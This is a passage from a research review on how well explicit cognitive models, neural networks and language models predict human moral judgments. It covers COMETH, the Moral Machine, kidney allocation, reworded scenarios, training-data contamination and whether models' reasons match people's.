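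| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| Average | 45% | 59% |

COMETH did much better on three of the six actions and worse on the other three. Some of its gains may come from learning which answer people usually give about an action. If most people support killing to protect someone in nearly every version of the scenario, a system that always predicted "support" would score well without using any details of the scenario. Morlat and colleagues do not compare COMETH with a baseline of this kind.

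COMETH's structure was of little use until the researchers fitted it to people's judgments. When they kept its contexts and features but skipped the step that learns the weights, its score fell to an average of 27 percent, below the 33 percent expected from guessing at random among three answers.

A smaller test gives stronger support for structure. On a separate set of 50 theft scenarios, Morlat and colleagues compared COMETH's scoring method with three standard ones. COMETH's method picked the right context 82 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the best alternative. All the methods had human answers to learn from, so access to those answers can't explain the gap. But the test covered only one action, and it scored the choice of context rather than the moral verdict.

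The small number of judges weakens all of these results. With 17 judges and three possible answers, chance produces an average divergence of about 0.06 between a scenario and the context it belongs to, and would push roughly one scenario in eight over the 0.12 limit. Morlat and colleagues chose that limit using artificial samples of 1,000 judgments each, where chance has far less effect.

Their cross-validation was also lenient. For each action, they held out two of the 50 scenarios, fitted the weights to the other 48, and repeated this 25 times. They don't mention rebuilding the contexts and features each time. If they built these once from all 50 scenarios, the answers to the held-out scenarios had already helped shape the contexts. Even a stricter version would only have tested new circumstances around a familiar action, because the other 48 scenarios were about the same action.

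### Fifteen million choices about self-driving cars

COMETH learned from about 5,000 judgments. The Moral Machine has collected about 40 million, enough to study how the value of structure changes as the number of judgments grows. In each of its dilemmas, a self-driving car can stay in its lane or swerve, and the potential victims come from 20 types, including a girl, a male executive, a criminal and a dog.

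Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, tested how much an explicit model could learn from a few answers. Their model describes characters by shared features such as "young" or "doctor" and gives each feature a weight. It adds up the weights for everyone each choice would save, then converts the difference between the totals into a probability of swerving, using the same S-shaped curve as Hank's formula.

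Each person has their own weights, but the model assumes that these vary around a group norm. When someone has answered only a few questions, their estimated weights therefore stay close to that norm. The model also learns which weights are correlated. For example, someone who values infants highly probably values pregnant women highly too.

Kim and colleagues fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the remaining five, using samples of four to 128 people. Accuracy rose with the number of people. A version that treated everyone as unrelated did not improve with more people, because it did not use one person's answers to predict another's. The largest sample supplied only 1,024 answers for fitting, which suggests that well-chosen assumptions can partly make up for scarce data. However, Kim and colleagues did not compare the model with a neural network.

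*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) compares an explicit model with a neural network trained on the same human judgments, drawn from 15.2 million choices between two groups of pedestrians. The explicit model gave each type of character a value, added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, and had 22 adjustable parameters. The neural network had more than 3,000. It was not a language model, and it received each dilemma as a list of 42 numbers. Both models were tested on dilemmas absent from the training set. This design avoids the problem with comparing fitted hybrids to an unfitted GPT-4, where only the hybrids were fitted to the human judgments.

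With small samples, the explicit model did very well and the network did badly, but the network kept improving with more data while the explicit model improved little. In an earlier version of the work, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), the network predicted better than the explicit model once it had more than about 100,000 judgments. Very few moral psychology experiments are that large. These results favor the explicit model for studies the size of the Hank study, which had 360 respondents.

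That crossover point may not apply to language models. The network began with no knowledge of people, cars or dogs, but a language model has already learned a lot about them from text, so it may need only a few hundred answers to learn how a particular group of people responds.

### How the network exposed missing features

Agrawal and colleagues then used the network to improve the explicit model. The obvious approach would be to look for dilemmas where the model's forecasts were furthest from people's answers, but the largest gaps often come from flaws in the data. If *y* is the observed answer, *g* the explicit model's forecast and *f* the true tendency in the population, then on average

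$$(y - g)^2 = (f - g)^2 + \sigma^2$$

where σ² is the noise in the answers. A researcher wants to find cases where *f* and *g* differ, but *f* is unknown. Once a network has learned from enough answers, its forecasts may be closer to *f* than the raw answers are. The researchers therefore looked for the largest gaps between the explicit model and the network. They called the method scientific regret minimization, because it concentrates on errors that a better model could have avoided.

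The largest gap between the explicit model and the raw data shows why this helps. In that dilemma, a car was heading for four people, and swerving would have killed a dog and three cats instead. According to the data, 99.4 percent of 649 respondents chose to kill the people. The explicit model predicted 11.5 percent and the network 16.8 percent. In 44 similar dilemmas, the observed figure was between 11 and 26 percent. Sampling error could not plausibly produce a gap that large among 649 independent respondents, so something probably went wrong with the data for that dilemma, and a theorist would have wasted time trying to explain the result.

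The cases where the two models disagreed were more useful. In one dilemma, a pregnant woman was crossing illegally, a cat was crossing legally, and the car had to swerve to spare the woman. Seventy-eight percent of respondents chose to spare her. The network predicted 80 percent, but the explicit model predicted only 41 percent, because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing outweighed the extra value it gave to a human. People also seemed to follow the principle that humans come before animals whatever the circumstances. Agrawal and colleagues added this principle and others, such as a preference for the young over the old, to the explicit model and repeated the comparison.

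| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Explicit, values of characters only | 71.9% |
| Explicit, with penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 75.6% |
| Explicit, after one round of revision | 76.0% |
| Explicit, after four rounds of revision | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Looking up the observed shares for each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is an optimistic ceiling because it uses the same answers it predicts. After four rounds, the explicit model matched the network, and a reader could still inspect every feature and weight. But the revisions added only 1.2 percentage points and made the model much more complicated. By the end it included combinations of three conditions, such as a car heading towards humans who are crossing illegally in a choice between saving humans and saving animals.

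Two of the contrasts found in the first round of revision, humans against animals and young against old, were among the six that the Moral Machine's creators had used to build the dilemmas. Respondents did not know this, but features that match how an experimenter generates cases may be less useful for cases from other sources.

Later rounds produced more surprising ideas, which Agrawal and colleagues tested in three preregistered experiments with new participants. The revised model put humans ahead of animals, but made errors when the human was a criminal. In one experiment, people saved criminals over dogs 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they saved other humans over dogs. Another experiment found some support for the idea that people excuse children who cross illegally, but are less forgiving when an adult is with them. Three of the four predicted differences in that experiment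 were statistically significant.

The researchers also gave the neural network the six contrasts as extra inputs. This improved its accuracy when it had few human answers to learn from and made almost no difference when it had many. Human insight about what matters therefore made up for some missing answers, and enough answers could replace it. This finding applies to new dilemmas built from the same characters and signals. More answers about cars might help a network much less with predicting judgments about queues.

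### Rules for one person's kidney decisions

In another comparison, about who should receive a donated kidney, every model learns from the same answers. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people as they chose between pairs of patients. Half used cutoffs or similar simplifications, such as considering whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Some gave each patient points and compared the totals. Four changed their minds during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty.

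A simple weighted sum can't represent a cutoff, because it counts the third dependent as much as the first. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can represent one. The model learns a separate curve for each feature, which converts a patient's value on that feature into points. It adds up each patient's points and turns the difference between the totals into a probability of choosing one patient over the other. One feature can also change the curve for another.

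The model was fitted separately to each of 55 people from two earlier studies, using 70 percent of a person's choices for training and the rest for testing. For one participant, the fitted model gave far more weight to whether a patient had any dependents than to the exact number, and almost none to past crimes. It counted extra years of life only when a patient had no dependents. A standard logistic regression, which gives each feature one fixed weight, missed both the cutoff between having no dependents and having any, and the effect of dependents on whether extra years counted.

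This extra detail barely improved the predictions. The new model was right 90 percent of the time in both studies, compared with 90 and 89 percent for logistic regression and 89 and 86 percent for a neural network. Its lead over logistic regression was larger, 89 percent to 85, on simulated people whom the researchers had programmed to use cutoffs and points. Perhaps real participants used such rules less strictly, or the pairs they saw rarely revealed the difference. The main argument for the more realistic model is therefore that people can read it, but Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether users understand and trust it.

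People's own inconsistency also limits how accurate any model can be. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to decide who should receive a kidney in more than one session. Models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions, which suggests that some participants had changed how they decided.

### A fairer experiment

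A fair comparison of explicit models and language models would give every system the same human answers to learn from. It would include at least these competitors:

- a language model asked directly, to show what it can do without any answers
- the same language model, recalibrated with two constants
- the same language model after further training on the answers, as with Centaur
- a regression on features that the language model rates
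- an explicit formula whose inputs come from the language model
- a baseline that forecasts the average share for every story

If the recalibrated language model did as well as the hybrids, fitting would probably explain the hybrids' earlier success. If the regression did as well as the explicit formula, the psychological theory would add nothing to accuracy. Researchers should also vary the number of training answers, say from ten to 10,000, because the Moral Machine results suggest that which model predicts best may depend on it.

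Two constants may be too few to correct a language model. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, GPT-4 preferred saving humans over animals more strongly than people did, while GPT-4o preferred saving the young less strongly (0.2, compared with 0.5 for people). Both models slightly favored saving overweight people, whereas human respondents favored the physically fit. Pulling every forecast towards one half would help with the first error, worsen the second and leave the third preference reversed. Researchers could fit a separate correction for each feature, but the result would be very close to an explicit model.

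The test should also hold out whole families of cases. For example, the systems might learn from stories about queues, neighbours' property and kidneys, and then predict answers about overfishing. Researchers would have to settle the features, groupings and formulas before anyone looked at the overfishing answers. They should write new stories and collect new judgments, because language models may have seen the published ones. They would also need more judges than COMETH had. With 17 judges and evenly split opinion, the observed share would differ from the true share by about 0.10 on average through chance alone, which is as large as the hybrids' whole error.

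Holding out whole families of cases would disadvantage the explicit models most, because each covers only one family. Regressions would also do poorly, since a weight for whether the art gets ruined doesn't help predict judgments about a queue. To compete, a model would need general variables, such as how much others lose, how much the person gains and what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. The queue study used scales like these, but nobody has yet shown that their weights carry over to other subjects. The experiment could therefore produce evidence against the belief that moral judgment relies on a few general procedures.

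Testing transfer would also take many families of stories. The rule-breaking collection has three, and because the stories within a family resemble one another, it would provide only three real tests, however many stories each family contained.

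## Whether language models follow changes of meaning in unfamiliar cases

A case can become new when its subject changes, as from queues to overfishing, or when a single letter changes. Cutting off an old man's beard to shame him is cruel, but if "shame" is changed to "shave", the act may be kind. Critics suspect that a language model bases its verdict on how closely the new sentence resembles text in its training data, and so repeats the old verdict.

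### Thirty familiar sentences with new meanings

Sarah Schröder, Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues tested this suspicion in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They argue that because language models are trained to continue text, researchers can expect sensible answers to text that resembles the training data, but cannot be sure of them when the text looks familiar and means something else. Most earlier language models, for example, treated "good" and "bad" as very similar.

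The researchers took 30 of the 464 scenarios on which GPT-3.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings. For each one, they wrote a second version that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. They recruited 400 people in the United States, of whom 374 passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded items from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models received the same instructions, along with some rated examples, and each answered every item ten times. The researchers warned both the people and the models that some items would seem bizarre and that the surprising words were not errors.

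| What Person X did | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigned to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Set traps to kill rats | 1.24 | −1.59 |

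In eight of the 30 pairs, people's average rating crossed the neutral point. GPT-4o-mini's rating never did, although it was more than two points milder for the rat traps than for the cat traps.

| | Correlation between the two versions | Average shift | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
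| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The human figure of 0.54 is a useful baseline for the last column because it is the score from using people's ratings of the original items to predict their ratings of the reworded ones, ignoring the edits. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.53 with the edited text in its prompt. Llama and Centaur scored slightly above the baseline, but with 30 items the difference could easily be chance. Centaur's extra training on ten million human choices gave it no advantage here over the Llama model it started from.

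The evidence against Llama and Centaur is weaker than the evidence against the GPT models. Llama and Centaur each gave two sets of ratings that were more alike than people's, but the difference was not significant after Schröder and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. However, the correlation with people's ratings fell significantly for all four models.

### How much thirty odd sentences can show

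Some of the reworded items are absurd. In one, Person X rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, Person X closes the elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". Such items divided the respondents. The standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of their spread, was about 1.6 for the original items and 2.2 for the reworded ones. A divided group's average rating tends to fall near the middle of the scale, so part of the human shift of 2.20 points probably reflects disagreement rather than a shared change of mind.

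That does not explain the largest errors. If the 374 people split evenly between the two versions, about 187 rated each item. With a standard deviation of 2.2, the average of 187 ratings has a standard error of 0.16. GPT-4o-mini's rating for the shaved beard differed from the human average by 4.3 points. It was also far off on sentences that should be clear to everyone. For someone who always pays off debts before buying food for their children, people's average rating was −0.32 and GPT-4o-mini's was 3.81.

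GPT-4o-mini may have treated "shave" as a typing error for "shame" rather than missed the change in meaning. Chatbot users often make typing errors, and a chatbot is more useful if it answers the question they probably meant. The warning in the instructions should have prevented this, but it may have had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, which is a small, cheap model. Under either explanation, a hybrid model built on GPT-4o-mini would have the same problem, because its formula would be given a humiliated victim as input.

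Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof that it is computationally infeasible to find, from observations alone, a model that responds as people do to every possible input. If so, every language model must fail somewhere. But the proof doesn't show whether the failures include ordinary moral stories. It also doesn't favor explicit models, because researchers fit those to observations too.

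The experiment tested only four language models, all well behind the leading models of December 2026. It is good evidence that a model can show a near-perfect correlation on familiar items and still fail on slightly altered ones. It quickly became outdated as evidence about language models in general.

### A reply with clearer sentences

Danica Dillion, who led the study that found the 0.95 correlation, has since answered the criticism with Liu and other colleagues in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026). They argue that the reworded items were a poor test because people could not make sense of them either. They rewrote 72 of the original scenarios as coherent new situations, changing things that matter to moral judgment, such as how much harm or help the act causes, how vulnerable the victim is, and whether the person acted on purpose. A sample of 727 people, representative of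 the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, rated the scenarios.

The models did much better on these items. GPT-5's correlation with people's judgments was 0.98 on the original scenarios and 0.95 on the new ones. GPT-4o-mini, which had done badly on Schröder and colleagues' items, fell from 0.97 to 0.94, and GPT-3.5 fell from 0.97 to 0.89. Averaged over four models, the error was 0.08 points larger on the new scenarios, a difference that chance could explain.

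Dillion and colleagues also asked people how confusing they found each item. Schröder and colleagues' reworded items averaged 2.70, compared with 1.58 for the new rewordings. On Schröder and colleagues' items, the models' error was 1.08 points larger for the reworded versions than for the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this gap to 0.63, and also adjusting for disagreement among the raters reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

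Dillion and colleagues conclude that the models' poor results were largely due to unstable human judgments. The data are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, because the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.44 runs from −0.21 to 1.08, a range that includes both no remaining gap and the whole of the original one. The researchers acknowledge that adjusting for disagreement may also remove some real difficulty, because people disagree about hard cases as well as badly written ones.

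The reply omits the most important number, how far people's own ratings moved between the two versions of the 72 scenarios. If they moved by two points on average, as in the earlier experiment, models with such small errors must have followed the edits, but if they moved by only half a point, a model that ignored every edit could have scored nearly as well. The reply gives no counterpart to the baseline of 0.54. The results show that language models give humanlike ratings to clear new sentences. The models probably also respond to the edits as people do, but the results don't establish this with certainty.

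Clearer writing in the items themselves improved the results on reworded items, although the paper's subtitle refers to "the Right Prompts". Dillion and colleagues did not find an instruction that makes GPT-4o-mini take "shave him" literally.

A different prompt did help with predicting disagreement. The researchers compared five ways of getting a spread of answers from a model. One asked for a rating 500 times and counted the replies. The other four asked about the spread directly, for example what proportion of people would choose each point on the scale. The researchers scored the forecasts by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to turn the forecast into the real distribution. On the new scenarios, GPT-5 scored 0.53 with repeated questions and 0.31 when asked for the proportions. GPT-3.5 did best when asked for an average and a standard deviation, which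 lowered its distance from 0.66 to 0.38.

This is relevant to the hybrids' main advantage over GPT-4, which is that they predict more accurately how many people would accept an act. Kwon and colleagues had to fit the hybrids to human answers to reach that accuracy. A newer language model may achieve part of the same improvement without fitting if it is asked a better question, although a distance of 0.31 is still large.

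### Changes that move people's judgments

Another way to test whether models follow meaning is to make a change that psychologists already expect to alter human judgment. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) did this in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, using 302 dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule for a good reason. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations on each dilemma, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. One variation spells out the good consequences of breaking the rule, such as preventing further crimes. Another adds vivid suffering, such as the hostages' terrified screams. The third replaces the strangers with someone close, such as "your family".

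The researchers put each version to 22 language models 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options. They also surveyed 132 people, mostly young Europeans, on 20 of the dilemmas. The table gives the average percentage-point increase in how often people and models chose to break the rule. The models' figures come from 108 dilemmas that had all three variations.

| Variation | People | Closed models | Open models |
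|---|---|---|---|
| Good consequences spelled out | 8.3 | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| Vivid suffering | 10.5 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| Someone close | 12.2 | 6.3 | 4.8 |

Models' and people's judgments shifted in the same direction for all three changes. The models responded most to explicit consequences, and they responded to a close relationship about half as much as people did. The ranking of the three changes for people is uncertain because the confidence intervals for the human averages overlap heavily. People and models also judged different sets of dilemmas.

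Sauter and Schirmer then asked whether the models' judgments shifted most on the same dilemmas as people's did. For GPT-5.1, the correlations were close to zero: 0.06 for consequences, 0.11 for suffering and 0.03 for relationships. For GPT-4o-mini, they were 0.40, 0.50 and 0.28. OpenHermes, a model with only 7 billion parameters, was among the closest matches to people, even though it agreed with them on just 35 percent of the original dilemmas. A model can therefore match people well on the original dilemmas, or on how their judgments shift when the story changes, without doing both.

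The human data behind these correlations are very noisy. Each person saw one of four versions of each dilemma, so about 33 people judged each version. With groups that small, the measured shift for one dilemma has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, roughly as large as the average shift. Even a perfect model's correlation would therefore have been well below 1. GPT-5.1's near-zero correlations justify running a larger survey but support little else.

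Individual dilemmas suggest how the models differ from people. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, people became moderately more willing to impose the ban after reading about the harm it would prevent, while some models reversed their answers. In stories with an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, the variations changed people's answers a lot but barely affected the models' answers. Sauter and Schirmer think this may come from training that rewards models for following instructions. Letting GPT-5.1 reason step by step before answering changed its average shifts by less than two percentage points.

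Models can also change their answers in response to irrelevant text, so a large shift alone is poor evidence of understanding. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), adding such text changed the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average in ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice, the collection Sauter and Schirmer also used. These figures ignore the direction of each shift, so they are not directly comparable with the averages above, in which opposite shifts cancel out.

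Models' verdicts on everyday stories are similarly unstable. According to *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), telling a story from a different perspective reversed 21 to 27 percent of models' verdicts, while edits designed to push the model towards a particular verdict reversed only 9 to 12 percent. People may also judge a quarrel differently when someone else describes it, so the reversals can't be counted as errors without a human comparison.

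Evidence from inside language models is mixed. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examined 14 small open models using pairs of phrases that differed by one to three tokens (words or parts of words). The components the models used to reach a verdict worked in much the same way whether or not the prompt included the word "morally". But other internal features that seemed to detect moral content responded mostly to that word.

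### Dilemmas built from a causal template

Editing old stories always leaves some of the familiar text in place. Fränken and colleagues, whose architect Noor renovates a park, instead generated whole new dilemmas in three steps:

1. The researchers draw a diagram of what causes what, with three settings. The harm is either a means to the good outcome or a side effect. It would either have happened anyway or not. The main character either causes it or fails to stop someone else from causing it.
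2. GPT-4 fills in the details, including a person, an action, a benefit, a harm and another possible cause of the harm.
3. A program joins these details into a separate story for each combination of settings.

Three settings with two options each give eight versions of a scenario, so 50 scenarios produced 400 stories. Because the versions share most of their wording, a difference in people's answers probably comes from the causal structure. GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both at once, so the researchers generated them separately and supervised that stage.

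The researchers tested ten of the scenarios. First, 80 people rated how bad the harms were and how good the benefits were, to make sure that neither overshadowed the other. Another 100 people then judged stories with mild harms and benefits. They were slightly more lenient when the harm would have happened anyway (by 0.24 points on the rating scale) and when it was a side effect (by 0.09 points). They judged failing to prevent a harm to be no more acceptable than causing it, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

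GPT-4 and Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, showed the same pattern. They rated the act as more permissible when the harm was inevitable or a side effect, and made no clear distinction between causing it and failing to prevent it. They did less well at judging whether the character intended the harm, often giving a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating.

This is modest evidence that language models can follow a change in causal structure across unfamiliar situations. It is only modest because the stories state the structure outright (the harm "would still happen because of a city mandate") and GPT-4 had largely written the text it was judging. The effects in humans were also weak. Fränken and colleagues suggest that readers may have added their own assumptions, for instance that somebody else would renovate the park if Noor did not.

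A researcher could in principle test an explicit model on all 400 stories, because the model of intention in trolley problems starts from this kind of causal diagram. That would allow a direct comparison between an explicit model and a language model on novel cases, but Fränken and colleagues tested only people and language models.

Generating stories has become much easier since then, but collecting human answers has not. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares eight models on 1,000 generated stories, using a measure of similarity in meaning instead of human answers. Such a test can show whether a model's answers stay consistent when a story changes, but not whether people would give the same answers. The lack of human answers matters because Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025) found in *Discerning What Matters* that several models did significantly worse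 than people at spotting the relevant features of new stories that also contained irrelevant details.

### Test questions in the training data

Newer language models will probably do better on most of these tests, but higher scores would not necessarily mean that they generalize better. Researchers publish their test questions online, often with the human answers, so a model trained later may have seen both, a problem known as *contamination*.

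Suppose a model gets 70 percent of unfamiliar moral stories right. If its training data included the answers to 40 percent of a test, and it reproduces them all, its score will be 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 70 = 82 percent. It gains 12 points without getting any better at judging unfamiliar stories.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a broader version of this difficulty, which Julia Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem". It is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. The training data can help a model on a test even if it doesn't contain that exact test.

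The tests of rewording can also end up in models' training data. Schröder and colleagues posted their 30 pairs, with the human ratings, in August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month, so it had probably not seen them, but later models may have. If a 2026 model rates the shaved beard as harmless, it may have understood the sentence or learned the published answer.

Outsiders can rarely check whether a model was trained on a particular case, because companies such as OpenAI disclose little about their training data. Sauter and Schirmer note that 21 of their 22 models have training data recent enough to include the dilemmas they started from, which other researchers published in 2023. They considered the risk small because they found no widespread online discussion of the dilemmas, but a model could have learned from the dataset itself. Their own variations were new, which gives some protection.

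Comparing a model's performance on original and edited stories can help detect contamination, because a model that merely repeats memorized ratings should do worse on the edited ones. In Dillion and colleagues' test, the models' error was barely larger on the new scenarios. Unless people's ratings hardly changed between the original and new scenarios, memorized ratings cannot explain most of the models' success in that test.

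Dillion and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 to predict average responses to 36 questions about family values in an international survey covering 32 countries. The organisers published the results in August 2025, after both models' training data ended, so neither model could have learned from them. Across countries and questions, the correlation between predicted and real averages was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama.

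Those figures are far below the 0.95 for short moral scenarios. Contamination could explain the gap, but so could the difficulty of the task, since predicting how Japan and Denmark differ on a question about family life is harder than telling a kind act from an assault. The material was also not entirely new, because the survey was the fifth in a series on family and gender roles. The models may have learned from earlier answers to similar questions.

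### Fresh cases with fresh answers

The most direct test would be to write new cases after a model's training has ended and collect human answers at the same time. Researchers would keep the cases and answers private until every system had made its predictions, and would give the systems no internet access.

The two cases in each pair should differ by an edit that ought to change people's judgments in some pairs and ought not to in others. A separate group could first check that every version makes sense, to avoid another dispute like the one about mosquitoes. To measure the change in the share of people who judge an action acceptable with a standard error of about five percentage points, researchers would need around 200 people for each version, six times as many as Sauter and Schirmer had.

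Studies should also score predicted changes in acceptance separately from predicted levels. Suppose an edit to a scenario raises the share of people who accept an act from 20 to 70 percent. One model forecasts 50 percent before the edit and 100 percent after it, while another forecasts 45 percent both times. The second model has the lower mean absolute error, 25 points against 30, even though it predicts no change and the first predicts the 50-point rise exactly.

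The cases in a test like this would stay unfamiliar to models only briefly. Researchers must publish the cases and answers so that others can check the work, but the next generation of models can then train on them, so somebody has to write a new set.

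## Whether matching answers rest on the same considerations

A model can predict people's verdicts correctly while giving weight to different facts than people do. This may not cause errors in familiar cases, where the facts that matter tend to occur together. In a novel case they can occur separately, and the model's prediction may then be badly wrong.

### Two forecasters and a broken promise

Suppose Ann and Ben each predict what percentage of people will accept an act. Both start at 90 percent. Ann takes off 60 points if the act breaks a promise and 10 if it hurts somebody. Ben takes off 10 points for breaking a promise and 60 for hurting somebody.

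| What the act does | Ann's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 90% |
| Breaks a promise and hurts somebody | 20% | 20% |
| Breaks a promise but hurts nobody | 30% | 80% |
| Hurts somebody but breaks no promise | 80% | 30% |

In everyday stories, a broken promise usually hurts somebody, as when a man forgets to drive his friend to the hospital. Ann and Ben agree about how people will judge him. But suppose he promised his dying father that he would visit the grave every week, and he stops after a year. Nobody suffers, so their forecasts now differ. Ann forecasts that 30 percent of people will accept this, and Ben forecasts 80 percent.

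A held-out test with stories from the same collection could easily miss the difference. If 96 of 100 stories have both features or neither, the two forecasts differ in only four, and the average gap across the test is 2 points. Ann and Ben would therefore get nearly the same score, even if only one of them weighs the features as people do.

The argument depends on novel cases in which a promise is broken without harm, or harm occurs without a broken promise. If the two always went together, Ann's and Ben's forecasts would never differ.

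### Asking for reasons

The simplest way to compare people's reasons with models' reasons is to ask both for them. *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, a study from the University of Ljubljana, used 500 items from ETHICS, a collection of moral test questions. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, and for most types of question they also picked their reasons from a fixed list. Language models did the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority verdict on 88 to 89 percent of items.

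People and models agreed less on their reasons than on their answers. In one item, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." Every person and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. Across excuses like this one, people chose "irrelevant" most often (38 percent of the time), and the three leading models chose "morally wrong" most often (57 percent). People also cited promise-keeping more than any other principle when they judged excuses. The models cited it much less, and harm, respect and justice more.

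The researchers also measured how far two lists of principles overlap by dividing the number of principles on both lists by the number on at least one. If one person picks harm and honesty and another picks harm and respect, the overlap is one third. The average overlap between people and models was 0.35 for everyday wrongs and 0.24 for excuses, compared with 0.42 and 0.27 between two people. A model's reasons therefore differed from a person's only slightly more than another person's did. The shift towards "morally wrong" is better evidence of a real difference because it ran in one direction across many items, but the comparison rests on only five annotators with similar Central European backgrounds.

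### The doctor who reports a colleague

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked respondents about another person's motives instead of their own reasons. In the story, Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for treatments that never happened. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In two earlier surveys, of 125 and 742 people, respondents rated Dr Bauer's moral character and four possible motives on a six-point scale. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to five language models. They collected 200 answers for each version of the story and matched the simulated respondents to the real ones by age, gender and student status.

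The models broadly reproduced how people ranked Dr Bauer's character across the four versions, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.95 in the comparison with the smaller survey. The table shows how much average ratings in that comparison changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
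| Good character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People thought that a doctor who reported fraud had a stronger sense of duty but no greater wish to help others. They also suspected more hostility towards the colleague. All five models rated the doctor who reported as more helpful, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. The human figure is uncertain by about half a point in either direction, so Llama's result is slightly outside the range and the other four are far outside it. Rescaling the models' ratings could not remove this difference, because people's ratings of helpfulness were the same whether or not the doctor reported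 the fraud.

A high correlation is also easy to get with only four versions of a story. Llama's ratings of character correlated at 0.92 with people's, yet it rated a doctor who kept quiet and one who went to the newspaper almost identically (4.09 and 4.08).

Hostility was also less strongly associated with character in the models' ratings. Among people, each extra point of hostility went with a character rating about 0.14 points lower. The link was significantly weaker in four of the five models, and close to zero in some. A story in which Dr Bauer reports the fraud out of spite could therefore distinguish people from models. If the spite raised perceived hostility by three points, and if hostility really lowers people's opinion of character, their character ratings should fall by about 0.4 points, while some models' ratings would barely move. That would be a small error on a six-point scale.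 Wu and Dreher did not test such a story.

The paper lists several limits. The study used a single scenario, and its analyses were not preregistered. Each respondent rated motives and character on the same form, so the correlations between these ratings don't show that respondents judged motives first. Many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can weaken a correlation. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same duty rating whenever Dr Bauer reported to the hospital or the regulator.

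### Estimating weights from verdicts

The reasons that people or models give may not be what produced their verdicts. Another approach is to work out from the verdicts themselves how much each feature counts. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, did this with stories from 24 papers in cognitive science. Twenty of the papers supplied 144 stories about what caused an outcome, and the other four supplied 62 moral dilemmas. The researchers collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story. Two experts then labelled each moral dilemma on five factors:

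- whether the harm is a means to the good outcome or a side effect
- whether it would have happened anyway
- whether the main character uses personal force, such as pushing someone
- whether the act also saves the main character or only saves others
- whether the main character acts on the source of the danger, such as a hijacked plane, or on the people it threatens

The weight of a factor is a difference between two averages:

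$$\Delta = \bar{Y}_{\text{present}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{absent}}$$

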